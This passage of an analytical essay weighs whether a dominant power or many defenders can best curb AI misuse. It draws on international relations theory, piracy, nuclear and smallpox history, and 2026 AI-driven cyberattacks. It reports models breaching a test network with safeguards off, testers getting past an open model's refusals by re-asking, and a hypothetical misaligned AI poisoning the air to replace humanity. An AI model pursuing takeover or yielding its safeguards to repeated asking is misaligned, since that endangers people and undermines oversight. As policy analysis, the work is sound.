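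Keohane thought cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline. Countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have a reason to keep their promises, and institutions help by making cheating easier to notice. The GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, had no enforcement powers before 1995, yet Stone and colleagues credit it with helping countries cooperate simply by clarifying what each expected of the others. This works for trade because a country that has been cheated can raise its own tariffs the following year, but the ability to retaliate later is much less reassuring if the first violation could be an engineered pandemic.

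The evidence for hegemonic stability theory is poor. Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". Tests on trade gave mixed results. Some statistical studies support the idea that a dominant power makes major wars less likely, but researchers still dispute it.

### When a few countries share the cost

Duncan Snidal, in *International Organization* (1985), pointed out that hegemonic stability theory combines two different kinds of hegemon. A benevolent one provides the public good and lets smaller countries benefit without contributing, while a coercive one makes them contribute. Both versions assume that countries can't act together without a leader. Snidal's models drop that assumption, and in some of them a hegemon's decline leaves the world better off, because a small group of countries takes over and provides the good together.

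Suppose three countries could fund a network to detect new diseases, and that a basic network costs 13 a year and a full one costs 18.

| | Benefit to country A | Benefit to country B | Benefit to country C | Total benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant, basic network | 14 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| A dominant, full network | 18 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
| Equal powers, basic network | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 13 |
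| Equal powers, full network | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 18 |

While A is dominant, it makes a net gain of 1 by paying for the basic network alone. Upgrading would cost A 5 and bring it only 4 more, so it doesn't upgrade. B and C have little reason to offer money because they already get the basic network free. The total benefit exceeds the cost by 5.

Once the three countries are equal, no one or two of them will pay for a network, since even a pair would gain at most 12 from a basic network costing 13, or 16 from a full one costing 18. Each country therefore knows that the network will close if it stops contributing. If each pays 6 for the full network, the combined gain rises from 5 to 6 and each comes out 2 ahead, which leaves even the former hegemon better off than before.

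The group has to be small. With ten equal countries, each would gain 2.4 from the full network. If one stopped paying, the other nine would still gain 21.6 for a cost of 18, so they would probably keep paying for it, and every country would hope to be the one that stopped.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that a small group of great powers can together stabilize the world in a crisis, as a hegemon would. It adds that the group needs an institution that makes its members' promises credible, as well as power and worldwide interests.

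Disease detection is an easy example because one country's money is as useful as another's. But much of the work of stopping misuse provides what economists call a *weakest-link* public good. If an attacker can work from any country, the world is only about as safe as its worst-policed territory. A rich country can't supply this good by spending more at home. It has to pay for policing in other countries or force them to provide it.

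In a model by Stone and colleagues, a leading state faces a trade-off between how many states cooperate and how much they contribute. It chooses how much to demand of its partners, and the more it demands, the fewer join. A very large leader gets a narrow coalition of heavy contributors, while a weaker one gets a broader coalition that does less. Participation generally rises as the leader declines.

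A hypothetical world of 100 countries with ten dangerous groups in each shows why neither is enough. A narrow coalition of 40 countries that stops 99 percent of its groups leaves 604 at large worldwide. A broad coalition of 95 countries that stops half of theirs leaves 525. However, the leader in this model can't compel countries to join, which is the one power that advocates of a hegemon want it to have.

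### The security dilemma

Jervis's security dilemma describes how states that only want safety can frighten each other into an arms race. He argued in 1978 that its severity depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether states can tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack.

| | Others can tell defense from attack | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defense is easier | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | States alarm each other, but can still make themselves safe |
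| Attack is easier | Aggressors give themselves away, so others have some warning | Every precaution looks like a threat, and striking first may be the safest choice |

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives an example of how the balance between offense and defense changes the reward for striking first. In the example, a surprise attack would turn a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. This would decide the war if attackers needed only one and a half times the defender's forces to conquer the defender, but would achieve little if they needed three times as many.

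Jervis's other variable, whether defense can be distinguished from offense, matters a good deal for biological defense. Rivals can see that an air filter is harmless. But a laboratory that tests vaccines against engineered pathogens may have to keep those pathogens, and from outside it may look just like a weapons laboratory. Many well-defended countries could frighten each other less by choosing defenses like air filters where those work well enough.

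### What the wars of Europe show

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, thought that the number of great powers mattered most and that two were safer than several. His evidence was that several great powers existed before each world war and only two during the Cold War. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, tested this on Europe between 1495 and 1559, when the system went from several great powers to two. Instability hardly changed, so Hopf preferred to explain it by the offense-defense balance, in which he included military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how much each conquest helped a state make the next one.

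That is better evidence against Waltz than for Hopf's alternative. Fearon (1997) observes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that, by Hopf's own reckoning, the offense-defense balance didn't change much in those years either, so the case can't show what happens when it does. In *Polarity and International Stability*, an exchange with Hopf, Manus Midlarsky argued instead that the number of great powers does affect war, but how much depends on how scarce resources are.

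Van Evera looked for periods in which the balance changed. The table gives his estimates for Europe's great powers, which combine military factors with diplomatic ones, such as whether Britain was willing to help victims of aggression.

| Years | Side with the advantage | Side leaders thought had it | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
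| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

War correlates more closely with leaders' beliefs about whether attackers have the advantage than with whether they actually do. Before 1914 every major European army planned to attack, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense very strong. Leaders could make a similar mistake about AI and go to war over an advantage that no country has.

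Van Evera also examined the United States, which is protected by two oceans. It fought other great powers three times in two centuries, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He considers this a fairly weak test, since democracy or the absence of great-power neighbors might explain the difference, and he trusts the European results more.

Fearon doubts those too. He notes that Van Evera's account of the years after 1815 relies almost entirely on diplomacy, first Britain's, until 1870, and then that of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck. Counting diplomacy as part of the balance comes close to saying that wars are rarer when countries act to prevent them.

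Fearon prefers to infer the offense-defense balance from wars between equals, taking long, indecisive wars as a sign of strong defense and short, decisive ones as a sign of strong offense. By this measure, defense was stronger in 1648–1789 than in 1815–1913. Yet great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period, about once every seven years, and only four times in the later one, about once every 25 years. Earlier wars involving at least one great power were also bloodier, killing an average of 152,000 great-power soldiers in battle, compared with about 39,000 later. The median war lasted four years in the earlier period and less than ten months in the later one.

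His explanation is that rulers fear decisive wars. Suppose a war between two equal states will end in either total victory or total defeat, each equally likely. A ruler who fears losing everything might value a share *x* of the territory at √*x*. War is then worth 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the territory in peace, because √0.25 is 0.5. Each ruler would accept any share above a quarter, so they can agree on any division between 25 and 75 percent. Now suppose that victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each side with half the territory are equally likely. War is less risky, so its value rises to 0.57, neither ruler will accept less than 32 percent, and the range of possible deals narrows to between 32 and 68 percent.

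Van Evera finds this logically sound but replies that very few leaders have ever cited the ease of attack as a reason for caution. Fearon's measure also has a weakness. If nineteenth-century rulers started only the wars they expected to win quickly, those wars would be short even if most possible wars would have been long.

Two other facts fit the usual theory better. Fearon counts 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 of them between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, and distance generally helps defenders. No two major powers have fought a large war since nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about. Wars between great powers had also been getting rarer since 1495, so something other than nuclear weapons may explain part of the peace.

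Researchers get different results partly because they measure different things. Jack Levy complained in 1984 that writers used "offense-defense balance" variously to mean the ease of conquest, the cost of forces or the advantage of striking first, and that they often disagreed about whether a given period favored offense or defense. He thought the concept was too vague to be useful. Glaser and Kaufmann answered with the cost ratio described earlier, and they hold that analysts should calculate it as if each side uses its weapons as well as it can. Fearon thinks this depends on the purpose, because predicting what governments will do requires knowing the plans they actually have, including the bad ones.

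He also warns against confusing the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. Germany overran France in 1940 partly because it had worked out how to use tanks and its enemies hadn't. During the Cold War, when both sides understood tanks, many analysts thought tanks favored defenders. Similarly, if the first country with very capable AI defeated its rivals, its victory wouldn't show that AI favors attack, because it might have won only by being first.

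Having many defenders doesn't ensure that they will ally against whoever gets ahead. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review essay on four books about the balance of power, reports that the books' combined evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold. Countries sometimes unite against a leading power, as Europe did against Napoleon, but they can act too late.

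### Conquest in China and Japan

The states of ancient China failed to stop a dominant power in time. Van Evera describes a system of about two hundred states in the eighth century BCE, which fought under a code that forbade killing the wounded and fighting in certain seasons. Until about 550 BCE, defenders often won. Then conscript infantry replaced chariots, armies grew large enough to surround a border fort and keep advancing, and engineers built better siege towers and catapults. By the late fifth century BCE seven states remained, and between 230 and 221 BCE Qin (Ch'in in older spelling) conquered the rest.

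The centuries before unification were perhaps the bloodiest in Chinese history. Easier conquest eventually ended the wars between states, but only after generations of worse wars. Van Evera warns that historians know too little about the period to rule out other causes.

Peace under the Qin didn't last. The first emperor is said to have collected the weapons of the defeated states and melted them down into statues. The regime also relied on forced labor and harsh punishment, and rebels overthrew it in 206 BCE, 15 years after unification. The empire survived under the next dynasty, which lasted much longer, but people living in 206 BCE faced a civil war in place of the earlier wars between states.

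Japan's unification around 1600, which Bressler and colleagues cite in support of their U-shaped model, lasted longer. Regional lords had fought each other for more than a century before three successive warlords brought the country under one authority, using large infantry armies and the guns that Portuguese traders had introduced in 1543. After 1615 the Tokugawa shoguns kept the peace for about 250 years, with one serious rebellion in the 1630s.

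Japan's Tokugawa shogun was a hegemon in the full sense, because more than two hundred lords kept their own lands and armies but couldn't fight each other. The lords had to spend part of their time in the shogun's capital and leave their families there as hostages. Peasants had already lost their weapons in the "sword hunt" of 1588, before the Tokugawa shoguns took power. The shoguns also banned Christianity and made it a capital crime to go abroad and return.

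Japan is probably the best historical example for someone who wants a hegemon to keep dangerous weapons out of many hands. Officials could collect swords because a sword is hard to make and easy to recognize, but they couldn't have collected a recipe in the same way. Control also had a drawback, because the shoguns' rules applied only in Japan, and when American warships arrived in 1853, the country had no navy that could turn them away.

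### Pirates, atomic bombs and smallpox

Pirates resemble the small groups that might misuse AI more than conquering armies do. For centuries, corsairs from Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli captured ships in the Mediterranean and enslaved their crews. Larger powers, including Britain with its dominant navy, could have stopped them long before they did, but tribute was cheaper than war, and the raids often hurt their smaller commercial rivals more. In 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers and forced it to release its captives. France, a weaker naval power than Britain, finally ended the raids by conquering the city in 1830, and it ruled the country until 1962.

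Several powers and the shipping industry together suppressed piracy off Somalia. From 2008 the European Union, NATO and an American-led task force sent warships, as did China, India and Russia. The UN Security Council allowed them to enter Somali waters. Shipowners put up razor wire, sailed faster and hired armed guards, and bore most of the cost. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013.

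No single power commanded the effort against Somali piracy. The United States had by far the strongest navy, and it's hard to know whether the others would have managed without it, but much of the protection came from shipowners who paid to harden their own ships. Pirates also want money and want to survive, so they give up when the odds get worse. In late 2023, while navies were busy protecting ships from attacks in the Red Sea, the hijackings began again.

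Nuclear weapons are a harder case. The American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear materials. All its members help pay for the inspectors, and the United States contributes the most.

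A few great powers enforced nuclear nonproliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together despite their Cold War rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. American alliances gave Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and American pressure ended weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan. So a dominant power mattered a great deal within its own alliances, but the worldwide rules came from something closer to a governing coalition.

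That coalition slowed the spread of weapons but often failed to stop a determined state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years before Western governments broke it up. These failures were survivable because nobody used the weapons. A coalition with the same record would have failed badly against groups that wanted to use what they acquired.

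Eradicating smallpox took even less force. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the intensified program that the World Health Organization began in 1967. Vaccinators learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate everyone around it, so they didn't have to reach whole populations. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid roughly two thirds of it.

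Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since one infected country could have reinfected the rest. Two rival superpowers solved it with the help of dozens of poor states. No hegemon forced countries to take part, although some local officials vaccinated people by force. Every government wanted the disease gone, including those with the worst outbreaks. But a country asked to monitor its own laboratories or limit its AI companies may gain much less from agreeing.

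Smallpox also couldn't adapt to the campaign, as an intelligent attacker would. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet biological weapons program who defected in 1992, the Soviet Union, one of the campaign's two main sponsors, went on to produce smallpox as a weapon by the ton. By then most countries had stopped vaccinating because the campaign had succeeded, which made the weapon more effective.

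### Does the balance ever change for long?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks that people who expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defense should explain why earlier inventions didn't. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. Sequencing a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, and biological attacks have not visibly increased.

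Tabarrok suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An army has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. An invention that helps with either attack or defense therefore tends to help everyone with both.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. The number of states in a region might be a better indicator, and over the very long run states have become fewer and larger. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land.

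The same essay points out that a short period of offensive advantage may be enough for conquest. A decade in which attackers can win looks like a brief disturbance on a graph covering six centuries, but a balance that returned over the next thousand years would not have helped the six states that Qin conquered. A temporary advantage also gives whoever holds it a reason to act quickly.

The essay argues that a misaligned AI that wants to replace humanity might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. It could poison the air, for instance, because it doesn't breathe. Most human attackers do have to worry about their own weapons, which supports Tabarrok's argument in the case of major powers. Residual attackers don't have to, because someone willing to die in a plague doesn't need a vaccine against it. An invention that makes plagues easier to start can therefore help such a person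 without any matching need for defense.

The graph's record of the worst wars isn't reassuring, either. Conflicts that killed more than 100 people in every 100,000 worldwide don't appear before 1600, and afterwards they occur several times a century. A reader of the essay plausibly suggested that wars may have come to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed around 4.5 percent of the population where it took place, but its deaths were a tiny share of the world's population. If so, the change is in how far wars spread, and someone who could release a contagious weapon would not need a world war to spread it.

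## Cyberattack and defense since AI agents came into use

Cybersecurity is the one field in which many governments, companies and criminals already use capable AI against each other. They increasingly use *agents*, AI systems that break a goal into steps, run software tools and use the results to decide what to try next. The record so far is the earliest evidence of what happens when many people have obedient AI. It's an imperfect guide to other weapons because the damage from hacking can often be undone, since a company can usually rebuild a hacked computer from a backup.

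### What favors each side

Researchers have argued for decades about whether computer networks favor attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side. Attackers choose whom to strike, when and why, and they need only one success. They can tolerate tools that often fail, while defenders have to keep everything running and wait for approval before they change anything. But defenders design the network that attackers have to cross. They can watch all of it, put several barriers in the way and keep spare systems in case one fails. They also outnumber attackers and don't have to hide from the police.

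Lohn then considered how AI might change each argument and found that it would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer for the whole field. The costs are also very uncertain. Lohn and colleagues had earlier found estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, thinks that asking whether offense or defense has the advantage makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) compares each side's benefit minus its cost, instead of costs alone. Its main example is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed Iran's program by less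 than three months. The attackers may still have thought it worthwhile. Suppose an operation costs the attacker $100 million and the victim $10 million. Judged by cost alone, defense has a tenfold advantage, but an attacker who values the result at $1 billion would still go ahead.

Most of Stuxnet's cost went to gathering intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and people usually don't write that sort of knowledge down, so an AI agent can't look it up. This suggests that AI will make it cheap to steal data and shut down networks before it does the same for sabotaging machinery. Slayton warns against relying on this, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay for the intelligence.

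### Organizations that are slow to patch

Slayton blames most failures of defense on poor management. Better AI may not fix that, because a software company's security updates protect only the customers who install them. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish "leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software and employ few security staff. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

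This neglect has been more reasonable than it looks, because skilled hackers are scarce and have mostly gone after targets likely to repay the effort. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time and yields $20,000 if it works. The attack is worth trying only if the chance of success exceeds 25 percent, so a company that keeps the chance down to 5 percent can expect hackers to leave it alone. If an AI agent does the same work for $200, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the company becomes worth attacking even though its defenses are as good as before.

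Murphy and Stone expect many companies to spend more on security only after attackers have done them substantial damage. Attacks also harm other people, such as customers whose card numbers leak, and companies rarely have to pay for that harm.

Attackers can study an update to learn which flaw it repairs, so speed matters as well as cost. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 that found turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. A company that installed every update within two weeks would usually have been protected in time. If an agent needs only a day, the same company may be exposed for 13 days before it installs each update.

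This weakens the case for many defenders. Defenders who harden their systems almost completely limit their risk from any number of attackers, as the model of software flaws showed, but Murphy and Stone think a large share of companies won't invest enough to do so.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. The expected surge in attacks didn't come at first. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

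On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker already had. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive. It also made them noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency thought standard security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

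The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI announced no arrests and didn't identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, as *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out.

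A campaign can target far more organizations than it breaches. The security company CrowdStrike linked one October campaign to a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organizations, including several foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them, or less than 5 percent. In a campaign that Microsoft attributed to a group aligned with the Chinese state, AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud systems. That group also took over accounts belonging to ConnectWise, a software supplier, and used them to reach the company's customers. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to an organization less than three hours after first targeting it.

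A group that succeeds in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts can still breach many organizations if each attempt takes few resources. If it could try 20,000 similar organizations instead of 200, the same rate would let it into as many as 900.

The reports cover break-ins more than harm. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that some of the attacks the NCSC saw caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network. A foothold may lead to no damage, or an attacker may use it months later, so the damage from this autumn's attacks isn't fully known. None of these accounts describes deaths or wrecked machinery, which fits Slayton's view that physical effects are harder to achieve.

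In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents, so these were cases of misuse in which the AI did what its operators wanted. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an openly available program for testing network security, which they adopted within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels by late November, of which 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate researchers, but the removal did not stop the program from spreading, and a hegemon would have the same problem unless it could search private computers.

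### How far an agent can get alone

The autumn attacks mostly exploited carelessness. In the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases provide little evidence of how AI would do against a well-defended network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building such a network. The network simulated a company that followed much of the standard security advice, and AISI did not plant a way in, as it had in its earlier simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into the network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

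| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The $200 attack in the earlier example is therefore realistic, at least for a network like this one. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so models went from complete failure to complete success in a few months.

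The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that nobody was watching the network or responding, that it was smaller than most companies' networks, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI therefore doesn't conclude that the models could avoid detection or do harm in a live network. The NCSC still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time, and an attack of the median length, 15.4 hours, could begin and end over a weekend.

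This is probably the most worrying result so far for the case for relying on many defenders, because good practice alone didn't keep the models out. It doesn't show how the models would have done against a network that other AI agents were defending.

### Repairs, and the damage they can do

AI also helps developers find flaws to repair. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts hadn't yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported the marked rise three weeks later, but both statements can be true if attacks have increased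 more slowly than repairs.

The number of repairs doesn't show whether developers are running out of old flaws to fix or adding new ones almost as fast as they fix them. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones. The ages of the repaired flaws would help settle this. If developers were running out of old flaws, they would find fewer and fewer serious ones in code that nobody had changed for years.

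Defenders also find it harder than attackers to delegate work to an agent. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because its malware either makes contact or doesn't. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it works on live systems, where a mistake can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. As Martin reports, Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each action and answer for it, and that organizations shouldn't wait for automated defense to protect them. Attackers can let their agents run overnight without human approval.

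Hurrying updates is also risky, because a faulty one can shut down the system it was meant to protect. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, outages hit Microsoft and US federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Skinner notes that officials blamed most on technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture also reported a security incident. The outages show how much disruption a technical fault can cause without an attacker, though Skinner doesn't link them to hurried updates.

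The NCSC wants organizations to patch internet-connected systems within hours instead of days. Suppose a company installs 100 updates a year, and one in a hundred would break something important if installed untested. Installing them all immediately would cause about one serious failure a year. Testing each for two weeks might prevent that failure, but an attacker who had an exploit one day after an update's release would have 13 days to use it. Which is worse depends on how many attackers are trying, and cheap AI agents increase that number.

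### Who gets the strongest models first

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before the public can. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic didn't release the model generally. It gave access through Project Glasswing to large organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

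Early access benefits many people outside the group, because a fix to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. The benefits don't extend to software that a hospital commissioned for itself, or to old machines that no longer receive updates. Early access therefore most helps already well-defended organizations and customers who patch quickly, and least helps the trailing-edge organizations that worry Murphy and Stone.

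This arrangement is somewhat hegemonic, because a private company decides whose software to protect first and people in most countries have no say. Those with early access also learn about flaws that nobody else can yet find. Slayton warned in 2017 that governments leave critical infrastructure open to attack when they secretly stockpile such flaws. A government could build a much larger stockpile if it gained exclusive access to the strongest model, or pressed the developer for a list of the flaws the model had found.

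But a hegemon can set security rules and enforce them on everyone else, and Anthropic can do neither. It can't make a hospital install an update, stop an attacker who uses another company's model, or make its rivals delay their releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in AISI's tests in the same month as Mythos Preview. A few American companies currently decide who gets the strongest tools first, but each decides separately. If they agreed on common rules for access and governments enforced them, they would together look much more like a governing coalition.

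Developers also have incomplete control over who uses their models. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models, or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Any safeguards the developer applies to its own customers also apply to resold access, but the developer doesn't know who the users are.

### How soon everyone else catches up

A head start lasts only until someone publishes a comparable *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download, run in private and strip of its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between frontier and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In 2025 AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier on hacking. In mid-2026 it tested two newer ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a gap of four to seven months.

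The two models came closer to the leading models on short exercises than on a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 stalled after about a third of the steps. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. At advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

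Estimates of the lag for AI in general are similar or shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

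When AI is improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55 percent as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 36 percent as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. If progress has sped up, the same lag means a wider gap.

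The gap can also be much wider for the most dangerous abilities than it is on average. NIST, the US standards agency, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on turning software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in about 20.

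The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's leading models during 2027. Organizations have time to install patches before then, but one that needs two years to replace an old system won't finish in time. Defenders face a new deadline with each new frontier model, so an organization this slow may always be behind.

### Has Buterin's forecast held up?

Buterin expects computer security to favor defenders in the end, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. The autumn's events give some support to part of this view. Developers are finding flaws at an unprecedented rate, and the attackers the NCSC observed relied on old weaknesses that standard precautions would have protected against. The evidence for a dangerous transition before then is stronger, because attacks have become easy before most organizations have taken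 those precautions, and the people who run defenses can't yet trust agents to act for them.

But nobody has shown that this transition will end. If defenders were gaining on attackers, it should be getting harder for each new generation of models to break into a well-maintained network with up-to-date software. So far the opposite has happened. In April a leading model could finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by November two could break into a much better defended one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, since AISI's simulated companies don't use AI to look for their own flaws between tests. A fairer test would give both sides the same model and let the defender use it first.

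Even if defenses eventually outmatched attacks, they wouldn't protect anyone who hadn't installed them. Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge companies could still be easy targets even if the largest technology companies became nearly impossible to hack. Automatic updates would help, as would laws that made companies pay for the harm their negligence does to others. Governments can also do some of the work themselves. Britain, for example, is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

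None of these measures needs a hegemon, because each country can take them at home. A hegemon would help more against the attackers themselves. Several of the best-documented campaigns came from groups in China, at least one of them aligned with the state, and other countries can't arrest those hackers without the Chinese government's help. But those countries might not want to accept the drawbacks of a hegemon to make such arrests while the usual damage is stolen data and downtime, which societies can survive and learn from.

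The known attackers also wanted information or money, so they had reasons to keep their victims' systems working. Lohn notes that terrorists have so far been among the less sophisticated hackers. For a few hundred dollars, agents could give the skills of a national intelligence service to a residual attacker who has no interest in keeping anything running. The autumn's record can't show how much damage that would do, because nobody has reported such an attacker with tools this good.

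## Trials and engineering studies of biological attack and defense

Nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release, whereas a company can rebuild a hacked computer from a backup. The pathogen replicates, and travelers may carry it across borders before the first patients reach a hospital. This makes biology the hardest case for a world of many independent defenders, because people everywhere could still get the disease if one country missed one attacker, even if 194 others caught all of theirs.

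Deterrence is also weaker here. A government that released a plague would risk infecting its own people, but a residual attacker accepts that risk. And investigators may need years to find the culprit. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. The FBI didn't publicly name its suspect, the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins, until 2008. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the danger ended soon after the letters stopped, but a contagious disease would have kept spreading while the FBI investigated.

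Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology for now. He thinks better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, but until then he expects to rely mainly on preventing attacks. Researchers have measured some aspects of both attack and defense, including how much AI helps people with no laboratory experience.

### Can AI make up for a lack of training?

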